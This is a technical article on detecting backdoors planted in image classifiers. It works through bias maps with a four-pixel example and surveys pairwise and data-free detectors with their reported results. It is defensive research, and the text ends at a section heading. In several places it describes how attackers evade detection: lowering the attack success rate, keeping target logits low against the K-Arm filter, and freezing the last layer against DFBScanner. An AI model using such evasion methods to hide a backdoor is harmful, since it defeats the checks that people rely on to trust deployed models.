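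Using a single blank image requires by far the least computation. Taking ten steps toward each of ten classes requires 100 gradient calculations per model, and for the 8→9 backdoor, the bright corner was already visible in the resulting map of class 9. An inspector could therefore start with a blank image, then use noise or data to examine any class whose map looks suspicious.

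## Why does the trigger appear in the target class's map?

The bright corner in Borji's map for class 9 follows from the formula for the gradient of the loss. We can show this by hand with a classifier that takes four-pixel images. The weights in this illustrative example are chosen to keep the arithmetic simple, but working through it makes clear which conditions the method depends on.

### Four pixels and three classes

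Suppose an image has four pixels and the classifier chooses between the digits 7, 8 and 9. Each logit is a weighted sum of the pixels, z_k = w_k · x. The clean classifier uses one pixel per digit and ignores the fourth, which represents the empty corner of an MNIST image. The backdoor changes only the weights on the fourth pixel, to −3 for the source class 8 and +5 for the target class 9.

| Class | Clean weights | Backdoored weights | Clean map | Backdoored map |
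|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | (2, 0, 0, 0) | (2, 0, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0, 0) |
| 8 | (0, 2, 0, 0) | (0, 2, 0, −3) | (0, 1, 0, 0) | (0, 1, 0, 0) |
| 9 | (0, 0, 2, 0) | (0, 0, 2, 5) | (0, 0, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 1, 1) |

The maps come from a blank image and ten steps of 0.1. Because the logits are linear, the derivative of z_k with respect to the pixels is simply w_k, and the gradient of the loss for a chosen class t becomes

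$$\nabla_x J = \sum_k p_k w_k - w_t$$

This is the average of the three weight vectors, weighted by the current probabilities, minus the weight vector of the chosen class t. A pixel brightens if its weight for class t is above that average and darkens if it is below.

On a blank image all the logits are zero, so each class has a probability of 1/3. For the clean classifier and class 9, the gradient is

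$$(0.67,\ 0.67,\ 0.67,\ 0) - (0,\ 0,\ 2,\ 0) = (0.67,\ 0.67,\ -1.33,\ 0)$$

The update moves each pixel against the sign of its gradient, so the third pixel rises by 0.1. The first two would fall but are already black, and the fourth doesn't move. In the backdoored classifier, the average fourth weight is (0 − 3 + 5)/3 = 0.67, so the fourth entry of the gradient is 0.67 − 5 = −4.33, and the fourth pixel rises too.

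The probabilities change as the image changes, but the fourth entry is always −5(1 − p₉) − 3p₈, which is negative for any probabilities, so the pixel is white after ten steps. When the inspector pushes toward 7 or 8 instead, the fourth entry is positive at every step, and the pixel stays black in both classifiers.

The maps of 7 and 8 are unchanged partly because the starting image is black. If every pixel started at 0.5, the clean classifier would leave the fourth pixel at 0.5 in all three maps, while the backdoored one would turn it white in the map of 9 and black in the other two. Maps made from noise should therefore have a dark spot at the trigger's position in the non-target classes. Borji describes his noise maps of the unaffected classes as "more or less similar" and doesn't mention such spots, so the effect in his networks may have been weak or hard to see.

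The example relies on three premises: the trigger is strong evidence for the target class, it sits where clean training images are empty, and the clean model favors no class there.

### A working trigger has to be strong evidence

In the linear case, the trigger must be strong for the attack to succeed. An 8 with the trigger is the image (0, 1, 0, 1). Its second pixel adds 2 to the logit of 8, so the classifier will return 9 only if the fourth weight for 9 exceeds the fourth weight for 8 by more than 2. The fourth weight for 9 must also exceed the fourth weight for 7. The weights in the table easily meet both conditions and give the triggered 8 a 99% probability of being a 9.

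If class 9's fourth weight is the largest of the three, it is above any weighted average of them, so the fourth pixel brightens at every step. So if a one-pixel trigger works on a linear classifier, that pixel must be bright in the target class's map. With a larger trigger, only the total weight over its pixels has to be large, so some of them could stay dark.

This is not guaranteed in real networks. A hidden unit might respond only when most of a C-shaped patch is already bright. Brightening any one pixel of a blank image would then have no effect on the unit, so the gradient would contain no information about the patch. The optimisation can also start from noise or real images, but these may not contain enough of the patch either.

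### Why an empty corner helps

During training, the gradient of the loss with respect to a weight in the linear classifier is

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial w_{k,i}} = (p_k - y_k)\, x_i$$

where y_k is 1 for the labelled class and 0 for the others. If pixel i is black, x_i is zero and the image has no effect on that pixel's weights. The corners of MNIST images are almost always black, so only the altered images determine what a bright corner means. No clean image pulls the weights the other way, and the backdoor doesn't change the logits of clean images at all, which is why accuracy on clean images doesn't reveal it.

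Putting the trigger in an empty region also allows the maps to differ visibly. Suppose the attacker puts the trigger on the third pixel instead, where a 9 already has ink. The third weight for 9 rises from 2 to 7 and the one for 8 falls from 0 to −3. A triggered 8 is now the image (0, 1, 1, 0), and the classifier labels it 9 with near certainty. But the map of 9 is (0, 0, 1, 0) with or without the backdoor, because the third pixel was already fully white. The other two maps don't change either. A trigger that overlaps the target digit's own strokes could therefore be invisible in maps made from a blank image.

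*Adversarial Fine-tuning for Backdoor Defense* (Mu, Niu and colleagues, 2022) formalizes the idea of an empty region in its analysis of a linear classifier. It assumes that all clean training images lie in a subspace with fewer dimensions than there are pixels, and that the trigger is a pattern P at right angles to that subspace. A patch in a corner that is black in every clean image meets this condition exactly, but a patch on a photograph usually doesn't, because photographs have varied content everywhere.

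They prove that training on triggered images gives the target class a positive weight along P and every other class a weight of zero or less, which is the pattern in the four-pixel example. They then consider one small change r that pushes all images toward the target class, and derive a lower limit on the share of r that points along the trigger. Niu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Unified Robustness Against Both Backdoor and Adversarial Attacks*, an extension of the same work, restate this limit, which simplifies to

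$$\frac{|r_\perp|}{|r|} \ge \frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + (\sqrt{2}+1)^2 (1+q)^2}}, \qquad q = \frac{\sqrt{2}\,K}{\ell\,|P|^2\,(e^{\tau}+K)}$$

Here r_⊥ is the part of r along P, |P| is the size of the trigger pattern, ℓ is the number of triggered training images, K is the number of classes, and τ is the margin by which the clean classifier gets its training images right.

The theorem supports the idea that the trigger contributes to the change, but it is too weak to establish the conclusion in both papers that the change is very similar to the trigger. Even with a huge margin or a great many triggered images, the right-hand side never exceeds 0.38, which corresponds to an angle of 67.5 degrees between the change and the trigger. At 90 degrees, they would have nothing in common. The actual share can be much higher, and in the four-pixel example it is 0.94 for the raw gradient on a blank image.

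### A weight of 0.01 lights the pixel as fully as a weight of 5

The premise that the clean model has no preference in the corner is the weakest of the three, partly because the corner is empty. Training usually starts from small random weights. If a pixel is black in every training image, fitting those images doesn't change the linear classifier's weights for that pixel, so they keep their random starting values. Weight decay, a common setting that shrinks all weights a little at each step, would make them smaller but wouldn't change their signs.

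Suppose the clean classifier's fourth weight for 9 is 0.01 instead of 0. On a blank image, the fourth entry of the gradient is 0.01/3 − 0.01, or about −0.0067. In the backdoored classifier it was −4.33, which is 650 times as large. But both are negative, so the sign step raises the fourth pixel by 0.1 in both classifiers. After ten steps, the clean classifier's map of 9 is (0, 0, 1, 1), the same as the backdoored one's.

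FGSM itself assumes the same attack strength in every dimension, according to *Detection Defense Against Adversarial Attacks with Saliency Map* (2020). This hardly hinders an attacker, but an inspector loses the information that would distinguish a trigger from a leftover weight.

A stray weight can cause two kinds of error. If it is in the reference model, the corner is bright in that model's map too, which hides a real trigger. If it is in a clean suspect model whose reference came from a separate training run, the suspect's map may have a bright pixel that the reference's map lacks, which looks like a backdoor. Borji's design mostly avoids this false alarm because each backdoored network would have inherited its reference's stray weights. The corner was also dark in his clean network's map of 9, so the premise held in the case he tested.

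A compact, recognisable shape in a class's map is much better evidence of a trigger than scattered bright pixels. With independent random weights, each pixel has about an even chance of being bright, but the chance that all seven pixels of a small patch are bright is about 1 in 128. The chance is higher in a convolutional network, which applies the same filters across the image, so neighbouring pixels tend to brighten or darken together.

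Averaging over many starting images may also help. It does nothing in a linear classifier, because a stray weight has the same sign for every starting image. In a real network, a weak preference is more likely to change direction between starting images and average out, while a strong trigger should keep its direction.

The most direct way to check whether a suspicious region is a trigger is to copy it onto ordinary images and see whether their predicted labels change. If an inspector brightens the fourth pixel of an 8, the backdoored classifier labels it 9, whereas a classifier with a stray weight of 0.01 still labels it 8 by a wide margin. Borji and Lin ran a similar test with whole bias maps. When they added another class's map to a digit at a strength of 0.8, the network often classified the digit as that class, and when they added a map to noise, the network almost always classified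 the noise as the map's class. A whole map also contains the digit's strokes, so a test for a trigger should use only the suspicious region.

The loss of magnitude may help reveal a weak backdoor. If an attacker weakened the backdoor until the fourth weight for 9 was only 0.5 and the other fourth weights were zero, the trigger would no longer turn an 8 into a 9, but its pixel would still appear at full brightness in the map for 9.

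### Do optimised inputs drift toward the target in real networks?

The four-pixel example also suggests what untargeted steps, which push an image away from its own class without aiming at another, should do. We can start with a clean 7, the image (1, 0, 0, 0), and apply steps of 0.1. The clean classifier stops returning 7 after six steps, when 8 and 9 are tied. The backdoored classifier returns 9 after only three steps, because brightening the fourth pixel is the quickest way to lower the probability of 7.

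Mu and colleagues found much the same in real networks. They made untargeted adversarial examples from 10,000 CIFAR-10 images. The clean model's predictions for these examples were spread evenly over the incorrect classes, which would be about 11% each. In backdoored models, more than 40% of the examples received the target label. When they repeated this with each of the ten classes as the target, the most common label changed to match. Clean networks sometimes put most noise images in one class too, but a class that attracted images for reasons unrelated to the backdoor would not change whenever the attacker chose a new target.

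The 40% figure comes from models with WaNet, a backdoor whose trigger is a slight warping of the whole image. Mu and colleagues report the same alignment for five kinds of trigger, including a BadNets patch, but give no separate percentage for patches. The alignment also held for all-to-all backdoors. Niu and colleagues later found the same pattern with other methods of making adversarial examples, including ones that, like FGSM, limit the largest change to any pixel.

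Both teams also compared the images inside the network. They took the output of the last convolutional layer as a list of features and measured the distance between the features of adversarial examples and those of triggered images. The two papers define their baselines differently, so the values in the table are only comparable within a column:

| Trigger | Mu and colleagues, CIFAR-10: distance to triggered images, clean → backdoored model | Niu and colleagues, CIFAR-10: distance to clean model's examples / to triggered images | Niu and colleagues, traffic signs: same two distances |
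|---|---|---|---|
| Patch (BadNets) | 102.58 → 85.11 | 2.09 / 0.97 | 1.18 / 0.87 |
| Faint stripes (SIG) | 135.91 → 78.18 | 1.86 / 0.93 | 1.41 / 0.33 |
| Blended picture | 124.22 → 75.09 | 1.60 / 0.82 | 1.10 / 0.22 |
| Pattern adapted to each image | 40.42 → 28.66 | 1.64 / 0.75 | 1.45 / 1.06 |
| Warping (WaNet) | 48.13 → 15.85 | 2.64 / 0.90 | 1.84 / 1.10 |

In every row, the backdoored model's adversarial examples are closer to triggered images than the baseline is, but the size of the effect varies by trigger. In the 2022 measurements, the distance fell by 17% for the patch and by 67% for warping. The patch again had the smallest relative gap on traffic signs, although on CIFAR-10 in 2024 its gap was similar to the others. The weaker patch results are a little awkward for bias maps, which are best suited to triggers like a patch in a fixed place.

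Mu and colleagues suggest that planting a backdoor creates "backdoor neurons", units that the trigger activates, and that gradient steps tend to activate them too. Their defence provides an indirect test. If adversarial examples act like triggered images, fine-tuning the model on them with correct labels should remove the backdoor. For the patch on CIFAR-10, this reduced the attack success rate from 100% to 2.37%, compared with 14.17% for ordinary fine-tuning on clean images. Averaged over all five triggers, the rates were 2.4% and 14.5%. These results are consistent with their explanation, though training on adversarial examples also changes a network in other ways.

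None of these measurements fully applies to bias maps. The experiments began with real photographs and used small, untargeted changes, while an inspector makes large changes toward each class in turn. Pushing an image toward class 9 will normally make the network label it 9, so only the changed pixels are useful as evidence. Similar features in a late layer don't imply similar pixels, because a network can map very different images to nearby features.

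### Images that already have the trigger

The reverse experiment starts with triggered images. In *Adversarial-Inspired Backdoor Defense via Bridging Backdoor and Adversarial Attacks*, Yin, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained six ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10, each with a different backdoor in 10% of the training images. The triggers included patches, blends, stripes and warps. The researchers then applied small untargeted sign steps to clean and triggered training images and counted the steps until the predicted label changed.

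Triggered images took more steps to change label than clean ones in all six networks. Of the triggered images that changed label, at least 40% changed to the true class of the underlying image. The four-pixel example gives the same result. A 7 with the trigger, (1, 0, 0, 1), is initially classified as a 9 and takes seven steps to change label, while a clean 7 takes three. By the seventh step, the fourth pixel has faded enough for the first to determine the label, which becomes 7.

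Yin and colleagues used the step counts, adjusted by a measure of the gradient's size, to identify altered training images. For the patch backdoor, they caught 96.66% of these images and wrongly flagged 1.40% of the clean ones. This is good evidence that the trigger strongly affects the prediction, but it doesn't show that images without a trigger move toward the target class. The method also requires the altered images, which someone inspecting a finished model doesn't have.

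### Fewer steps to the target

In *Low-ASR Backdoors*, Riaz and Yu (2026) studied attackers who deliberately lower the attack success rate to avoid detection. The attacker first plants an ordinary backdoor, then continues training on triggered images with their correct labels and stops when only a small share of triggered images are still classified as the target class. Riaz and Yu counted steps in the direction that matters for bias maps.

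To test whether any of the backdoor remained, Riaz and Yu took triggered images that the weakened model did not assign to the target class and pushed them toward it with gradient steps. This took about two steps on average, compared with about 30 for clean images on a clean model. Their study covered patches, blended pictures, warping and learned triggers on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and traffic signs, but they don't state which triggers, dataset or number of images they used for the step counts.

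The gap is large, but the groups differ both in whether the model has a backdoor and in whether the images contain the trigger. Much of the gap could arise because images with the trigger start closer to the target class. Suppose that the fourth weight for 9 in the four-pixel classifier is 1.5 and the other fourth weights are zero. A 7 with the trigger is still classified as a 7, and reaches 9 in two steps. A 7 without the trigger takes four steps on the same classifier and six on the clean one, so using images without the trigger cuts the gap from four steps to two.

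Riaz and Yu also computed saliency maps, which use gradients to show which pixels most affect a prediction. For triggered images, the area around the trigger stood out strongly in the ordinary backdoored model and more faintly in the weakened one, while the clean model's prediction depended mainly on the object. These maps are closer to bias maps because they show where in the image the effect is, but here too the trigger was already present. A simple experiment could provide the missing comparison by pushing the same untriggered images toward the target class on a backdoored model and on its clean reference, then comparing the number of steps and the pixels that change.

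## How can the source class be recovered?

Algorithm I makes one bias map per class. These maps show which class a trigger leads to, but not which class's images the attacker altered. In the four-pixel classifier, for example, the backdoor gave the trigger pixel a weight of −3 for class 8, the source, and 0 for class 7, yet the pixel is black in both maps.

This happens because a push toward 7 raises the probability of 7 against all the other classes, including 9. A bright trigger pixel strongly favours 9, so darkening it raises the probabilities of both 7 and 8. To find the source, the inspector has to compare classes two at a time.

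### One map for every pair of classes

Borji does this with Algorithm II, which goes through every ordered pair of different classes s and t. It pushes each starting input toward t and away from s:

$$x \leftarrow \text{clip}\big(x - \epsilon \cdot \text{sign}(\nabla_x [J(\theta, x, t) - J(\theta, x, s)])\big)$$

The algorithm then records the model's prediction, groups the images by s and predicted class, and averages each group. This produces a grid of maps, with a row for each candidate source class s that the images were moved away from and a column for each predicted class. The starting input doesn't have to be an image of s, and Borji again used white noise and data.

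The difference between the two losses is simpler than either loss alone. With softmax and cross-entropy, the loss for a class is the logarithm of a sum over all classes, minus that class's own logit:

$$J(x, t) = \log \sum_j \exp(z_j) - z_t$$

The sum is the same for s and t, so it cancels:

$$J(x, t) - J(x, s) = z_s - z_t$$

Each step therefore raises the logit of t relative to the logit of s, and no other class affects the step's direction. The gradient also doesn't shrink as the model becomes confident, unlike the gradient of a single cross-entropy loss.

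The drawback is that this method doesn't limit the logits of the other classes. When the inspector changes an image of a 3 to raise the logit of 9, the same changes may raise the logit of 4 even more, so that the image is classified as a 4.

### The grid for the four-pixel classifier

In the four-pixel classifier, the trigger pixel brightens whenever its weight for t is higher than its weight for s. Ten steps of 0.1 from a blank image give the following results:

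| Pair (from → toward) | Fourth weight of t minus that of s | Finished image | Predicted class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 → 8 | −3 | (0, 1, 0, 0) | 8 |
| 7 → 9 | +5 | (0, 0, 1, 1) | 9 |
| 8 → 7 | +3 | (1, 0, 0, 1) | 9 |
| 8 → 9 | +8 | (0, 0, 1, 1) | 9 |
| 9 → 7 | −5 | (1, 0, 0, 0) | 7 |
| 9 → 8 | −8 | (0, 1, 0, 0) | 8 |

If the inspector arranges these images in a grid, with source classes as rows and target classes as columns, the fourth pixel is white throughout row 8 and column 9. These cross at 8→9, the planted pair. In the clean classifier, all the fourth weights are zero and the pixel stays black in every cell.

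Algorithm II instead files each image by its predicted class. The push from 8 toward 7 produces (1, 0, 0, 1), which the classifier labels 9 because the trigger pixel adds 5 to the logit of 9, while the first pixel adds only 2 to the logit of 7. The image goes into the 8→9 cell, so the 8→7 cell stays empty. An inspector can avoid losing the row by recording the intended class alongside the prediction.

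A 7 with the trigger also has the image (1, 0, 0, 1), so in this example the 8→7 cell keeps its image only if the trigger doesn't turn a 7 into a 9. Suppose the fourth weights are −2 for 8 and +1 for 9. The classifier still labels a triggered 8 as 9, but it labels a triggered 7 correctly. The push from 8 toward 7 then gives the same image as before, but the classifier labels it 7, so the row is visible whichever way the inspector files the images.

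Stray weights can also produce a bright row and column, so the pattern alone is not evidence of a backdoor. In a linear classifier, any pixel with a different weight for every class has a fully bright column for the class with the highest weight and a fully bright row for the class with the lowest. As with single maps, the inspector should look for a compact patch that is missing from the reference model's grid.

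### Why the row may be missing

The row for 8 depends on the network having learnt that the patch counts against 8, but a backdoor can work without this. If the fourth weights were 0 for 8 and +5 for 9, a triggered 8 would still become a 9, but the pixel would not move in the 8→7 push.

Training on patched eights tends to produce a row that stands out. The training gradient for a weight is (p_k − y_k)x_i, as in the previous section. When fine-tuning starts, the clean network gives class 8 a probability near 1 on a patched 8, but the label is 9. The first updates therefore lower the patch's weight for 8 about as much as they raise its weight for 9, and they hardly change its weight for 7. If the attacker instead patches images of every class except 9, the patch's weights for all those classes fall and no single row stands out.

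A source-specific backdoor guarantees the row in the four-pixel classifier. The trigger works on an 8 only if the fourth weight of 9 exceeds that of 8 by more than 2, and it fails on a 7 only if the fourth weight of 9 exceeds that of 7 by less than 2. The fourth weight is therefore lower for 8 than for 7, so the fourth pixel brightens in the 8→7 push.

Borji made grids for all four of his MNIST backdoors, from both data and noise, and for the clean models. In the 8→9 grid, which he describes in most detail, moving images from any class toward 9 highlighted the C-shaped patch, so the column for 9 was clear. Moving images away from 8 highlighted the patch only "sometimes". He suggests that the row for 8 may appear because the procedure lowers the probability of 8 while raising that of the other class. He nevertheless concludes that looking across the rows and columns reveals both the source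 and the target.

That conclusion is a little strong for the source class, since he doesn't say how many cells were highlighted and knew which row to check. An incomplete row is plausible because nothing in his altered data limited the trigger to eights. Some images may also have moved from row 8's other cells into the column for 9, as in the four-pixel example.

If the column is clear but the row is missing, the inspector still has a likely target class. The missing row is a reason to suspect that the trigger works on more than one class, which the inspector can check by copying the patch onto images of each class. It doesn't show that the attacker used several source classes, because the network may have learnt the patch as evidence for 9.

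### The number of pairs

K classes form K(K − 1) ordered pairs, which is 90 pairs for ten classes and 999,000 for 1,000. With 1,000 starting inputs per pair and ten steps per input, Algorithm II needs 900,000 gradient calculations for MNIST, nine times as many as Algorithm I. It needs about 10 billion for a classifier with 1,000 classes.

If Algorithm I has already produced a legible patch, the inspector can look for the source class by copying the patch onto 100 images of each of the nine other digits. This takes only 900 predictions, which is much less computation than Algorithm II requires, and it tests the backdoor's effect on images of each class instead of inferring it from the logits. Algorithm II is therefore most useful when the inspector has no suitable images or can't isolate the patch.

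### Comparing how large a change each pair needs

The sign step loses information that could identify the source. In the four-pixel table, the weight difference is 8 for the planted pair and 5 for 7→9, but the trigger pixel is equally white in both maps. *Detection of Backdoors in Trained Classifiers Without Access to the Training Set* (Xiang, Miller and Kesidis, 2020) keeps this information by measuring how large a change each pair requires.

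For each pair, they look for a small change v that, when added to clean images of class s, makes the model assign at least a share π of them to class t:

$$\text{minimise } d(v) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \frac{1}{|D_s|} \sum_{x \in D_s} \mathbb{I}\big(f(\text{clip}(x + v)) = t\big) \ge \pi$$

Here D_s is the set of clean images of s, and d is usually the Euclidean length of v, the square root of the sum of its squared pixel values. The same v is applied to every image in D_s. The share of changed labels has no useful gradient, so the method uses gradient descent, starting from v = 0, to raise the average probability of t. It stops when the share reaches π, which is set to 0.8.

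The trigger is a change that works for the planted pair, so that pair should need an unusually small v. The four-pixel classifier shows the same effect. The smallest change that brings a clean image to a tie with the target class has length 0.24 for 8→9, 0.35 for 7→9, 0.56 for 8→7 and 0.71 for the other three pairs. In the clean classifier, all six lengths are 0.71.

To decide whether the smallest v is suspicious, they take the reciprocal of each length, so that the planted pair has a large value. A backdoor with one target class can involve at most K − 1 pairs, so they set aside the K − 1 largest values and fit a gamma distribution, a bell-like curve with a long right tail, to the rest. If the largest value would have a probability below 0.05 under this distribution, they flag the model and name the pair. Fitting the curve to all the pairs instead cut detection to about half, because the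 planted pair distorted the fit.

They tested this on CIFAR-10 networks with backdoors that used either small changes to four pixels or a chessboard pattern too faint to see. In the single-source attacks, the source was "automobile" and the target "truck". The table gives the share of the 25 models in each group that each method judged correctly. The ranges cover several variants of each method:

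| Group of models | Xiang, Miller and Kesidis | Neural Cleanse |
|---|---|---|
| Four pixels, one source class | 0.92–1.00 | 0.36–0.56 |
| Chessboard, one source class | 0.92 | 0.16–0.64 |
| Chessboard, nine source classes | 1.00 | 0.88–1.00 |
| No backdoor | 1.00 | 0.72–0.96 |

The single-source results are strong because the paper's method had to identify both the correct source and the correct target, while Neural Cleanse only had to identify the target. Neural Cleanse, from Wang and colleagues, looks for one pattern that causes images from all the other classes to be classified as the target, so it suits source-agnostic backdoors. All 50 single-source models had the same source–target pair, so the results are weaker evidence for other pairs.

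### When the trigger also works on other classes

The researchers also added each trigger to images of the eight classes that were neither source nor target. Many of the models classified a large share of these images as the target class too. The researchers call this "collateral damage" and attribute it to similarities between those classes and the source class.

The four-pixel example suggests another reason. Suppose fine-tuning lowers the trigger's weight for 8 and raises its weight for 9 by the same amount c. When c = 2, the network assigns a triggered 8 only a 79% probability of being a 9, but it already assigns a triggered 7 equal probabilities of being a 7 or a 9. Training the network to be more confident about triggered eights would therefore make the trigger work on sevens as well, unless the attacker also includes triggered sevens with their correct label in the training data.

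Collateral damage, where the trigger also works on classes other than the source, limits what any inspection of the finished model can recover. Whenever the method of Xiang, Miller and Kesidis named the wrong source in the main tests, the trigger sent more than 88% of that class's images to the target. The method had misidentified the class used to plant the backdoor, but it had still found one that the trigger affected strongly. An inspector who wants to know which images are at risk should therefore test the trigger on every class, even after finding a likely source.

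### What the pairwise search costs

Optimising a separate change for every pair of classes takes, in theory, the same amount of computation per round as Neural Cleanse, which searches once per target class, because each search uses images of only one class instead of nine. In practice, the paper's method took 698 seconds per model on average and Neural Cleanse took 912, because a change that works on a single class is usually easier to find.

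The method needs clean images of every class, but ten per class were enough to detect over 80% of the four-pixel backdoors. The researchers note that if the images have no labels, the defender can sort them by the model's own predictions.

A bigger limitation for someone looking for Borji's patches is that the method assumes the trigger is a small change. A visible object can have a greater length than the changes that ordinary pairs need. The basic method also failed on triggers that replace a patch of the image, and worked on them only when the researchers optimised a change to the output of the network's first convolutional layer. The same team's *Revealing Perceptible Backdoors, without the Training Set* (2019) presents a companion method for visible triggers, which compares how much of the image a pattern has to cover for each pair. The planted pair needs a much smaller area than the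 others, and that area can be anywhere in the image.

*Reverse Engineering Imperceptible Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks for Detection* (2020) uses the lengths differently. It tests each possible target class in turn, leaving that class's pairs out of the fitted distribution. Once it has found the target, it identifies the class that needs the smallest change to reach that target as one of the sources.

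### Searching pairs without any images

In *FREEEAGLE* (2023), Fu, Zhang and colleagues remove the need for images by working inside the network. They split it at a middle layer and keep the second part, which turns features into class probabilities. For each class, they optimise random features until this part strongly predicts the class, then record the probabilities it gives to all the other classes.

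With n classes, the method fills an n × n table whose rows are the classes it optimises features for and whose columns are the classes that receive the remaining probability. It covers every pair by optimising features for only n classes, and it does this twice and averages the results. If one column has an unusually high average, the method treats that column's class as the likely target. A high value within the column suggests that the class in that row is the source.

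Their explanation is that a backdoor must give trigger features priority over the source class's own features. The second part of the network therefore slightly suppresses the source's features and leaves the target class with more probability than usual, perhaps 0.01 instead of 0.00001. This signal differs from the one in a bias map. The four-pixel classifier would escape detection because its backdoor leaves the logits of a clean 8 unchanged, and 9 receives no more probability than 7.

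In tests on four image datasets, the method detected 70% to 89% of source-specific backdoors with patch, blended or filter triggers, while wrongly flagging 3% to 5% of clean models. Neural Cleanse detected at most 33% of the same backdoors. On MNIST, Fu and colleagues detected 78% of source-specific patch backdoors in about 18 seconds per model. These detection rates count every backdoored model that was flagged, whether or not the method named the right source.

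The method also needs some calibration. Fu and colleagues chose the detection threshold using 30% of their clean and backdoored models, but an inspector with a single suspect model has no such set to use. Similar classes can also make detection less reliable. A clean CIFAR-10 model gave "cat" a fairly high probability on features optimised for "dog". In one backdoored model, this kind of similarity made the target class stand out so little that the anomaly score was lower than the clean model's, so the researchers now flag unusually low scores as well. The method is weaker when there are few classes, because an outlier is harder to recognise among a handful of columns.

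In the extreme case of two classes, *Post-Training Detection of Backdoor Attacks for Two-Class and Multi-Attack Scenarios* (2022) does not rely on finding outliers. It finds a change that alters the label of one image and measures how often the same change works on other images of that class. It flags the model if the average share is above one half.

### Fewer searches, and more than one planted pair

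Later work reduced the computation needed for classifiers with many classes. In *Backdoor Scanning for Deep Neural Networks through K-Arm Optimization*, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2021) first use predictions on clean images to discard most source-target pairs, keeping a pair only if the target's logit is among the top 25% for at least 90% of the source's images. They briefly optimise a trigger for every remaining pair, then spend most of the time on pairs whose triggers are small or shrinking quickly. They sometimes choose a pair at random in case the backdoored pair looked unpromising at first.

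They also check the reverse direction. If two classes look alike, a small pattern can turn either into the other, whereas a planted 8→9 trigger shouldn't make it easy to turn a 9 into an 8. This check raised accuracy from 75–80% to about 90% on models from three rounds of TrojAI, a US government competition in backdoor detection.

In a test on 13 ImageNet models with 1,000 classes, six of which had source-specific backdoors, the full method was correct on every model and took about 4,000 seconds for each. An exhaustive search with Neural Cleanse took about two weeks per model. Thirteen models is a small sample. An attacker can also interfere with the first filter by training the network to keep the target's logit low on clean source images. In a test on CIFAR-10, this reduced detection from 100% to 70%, but it also lowered the model's accuracy from 80% to 71%.

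All these methods can work poorly if the attacker plants several pairs with different targets, as in an all-to-all backdoor. *UMD* (Xiang, Xiong and Li, 2023) finds a trigger for every pair and then tests whether it also works for other pairs. If the attacker planted 8→9 and 3→4 with the same patch, the trigger it finds for 8→9 should also turn threes into fours. A small pattern that merely exploits the similarity between two classes is less likely to transfer.

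They group pairs whose triggers transfer to one another, then check whether the triggers in the group are unusually small. This requires no clean reference model and no assumption about how many classes the attacker used. Across a range of such attacks, their average detection accuracy exceeded that of the best competing detectors by 17% on CIFAR-10, 4% on traffic signs and 8% on a small subset of ImageNet. The method also works with only one planted pair, which they attribute to collateral damage, since the trigger then transfers to classes the attacker never chose.

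However, the method still has to find a trigger for every pair of classes and then compare the pairs with each other. Ten classes require 90 triggers and 8,010 transfer tests, while 1,000 classes would require 999,000 triggers and nearly a trillion tests.

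## How can the comparison with a clean model be turned into a measurement?

Judging maps by eye isn't feasible when a classifier has many classes, as Borji acknowledges. He therefore computed one number per class, the Euclidean distance between the suspect model's bias map and the reference model's:

$$d_k = \sqrt{\sum_i \left(M_{k,i}^{\text{suspect}} - M_{k,i}^{\text{reference}}\right)^2}$$

The sum runs over all the pixels i, so a class whose map differs a lot between the two models has a large distance.

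### One distance per class

Borji plotted the ten distances for each of his four fixed-patch backdoors, using 1,000 optimised images per class. Each curve peaked at either the source or the target class. If the peak's position were random, it would fall on one of those two classes in one model out of five, and in all four models with a probability of 1 in 625. The distance therefore seems to respond to the tampering.

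It is less clear how an inspector could use these distances. One of the ten will be the largest even if the suspect model is clean, and Borji gives no threshold above which it should cause concern. He also doesn't report a false-alarm rate, or distances between pairs of clean models from which to estimate one.

The four-pixel classifier shows why the distance need not peak at the target class. With a blank starting image, the trigger pixel is white only in the backdoored map of 9, so the distances for 7, 8 and 9 are 0, 0 and 1. If every pixel starts at 0.5 instead, the backdoor brightens the trigger pixel in the map of 9 and darkens it in the other two. All three distances are then 0.5, because squaring a difference removes its sign. Counting only the pixels that are brighter in the suspect's map would single out 9 again.

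The distance also adds up small differences from all over the image. Suppose a patch turns seven pixels from black to white, and the other 777 pixels differ by 0.1 because of ordinary variation between models. The distance for the target class is 3.8, against 2.8 for a class without the patch. Within a 5 × 5 window around the patch, the distances are 2.7 and 0.5. The largest distance in any small window would be a more sensitive measure for compact triggers. The inspector would have to calibrate it on clean models, since searching hundreds of windows also turns up larger differences by chance.

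### Which model serves as the reference?

Borji compared each suspect model with the model it started from. An inspector can do the same when the supplier started from a public backbone. If the backbone's classes differ from the suspect model's, the inspector can fine-tune another copy of the backbone on clean, labelled images for the same task. Both models would then have the same starting backbone and the same classes, though their new output layers would probably have started from different random weights. This comparison can't reveal a backdoor that was already in the backbone, because the trigger could appear in both sets of maps.

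Even when both models derive from the same network, the comparison needs a control. Borji's suspect model had an extra round of training, and any further training changes a network somewhat. An inspector could measure this effect by fine-tuning a second copy of the original network on unaltered digits. Fine-tuning a third copy on 2,000 eights labeled 9, but without the patch, would separate the effect of the false labels from that of the trigger. Borji does not report either comparison.

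Without an ancestor, the inspector has to use a separately trained model. Training usually starts from random weights and goes through the images in random order, so a different random seed produces a different network from the same data. *Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario* (Berta, Danner and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work that found very different decision boundaries when only the starting weights changed. Bias maps probably vary too, because they come from gradients that depend on all the weights. A different architecture would probably add more differences.

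This variation may explain some of the false alarms in a recent benchmark. *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection* (Yu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight detectors on 1,200 backdoored and 210 clean models. BARBIE, which judges a suspect model against limits derived from clean models, caught 88% of the backdoored models but also flagged 59% of the clean ones. The researchers suspect these false alarms occurred because their clean models came from different random seeds. They also found that the thresholds of several detectors were no longer optimal when the dataset or architecture changed.

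DFBScanner compares a suspect model with the average of many clean models instead of a single one. Using only the last layer's weights, it calculates an anomaly score for each class and measures how closely the resulting profile matches the clean average. With settings tuned for each combination of dataset and architecture, it caught 97% of the backdoored models and flagged 1% of the clean ones. But an attacker can evade it by freezing a clean model's last layer while planting the backdoor, which cut detection to 12% on CIFAR-10 and 2.5% on traffic signs.

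### How far apart are two clean models?

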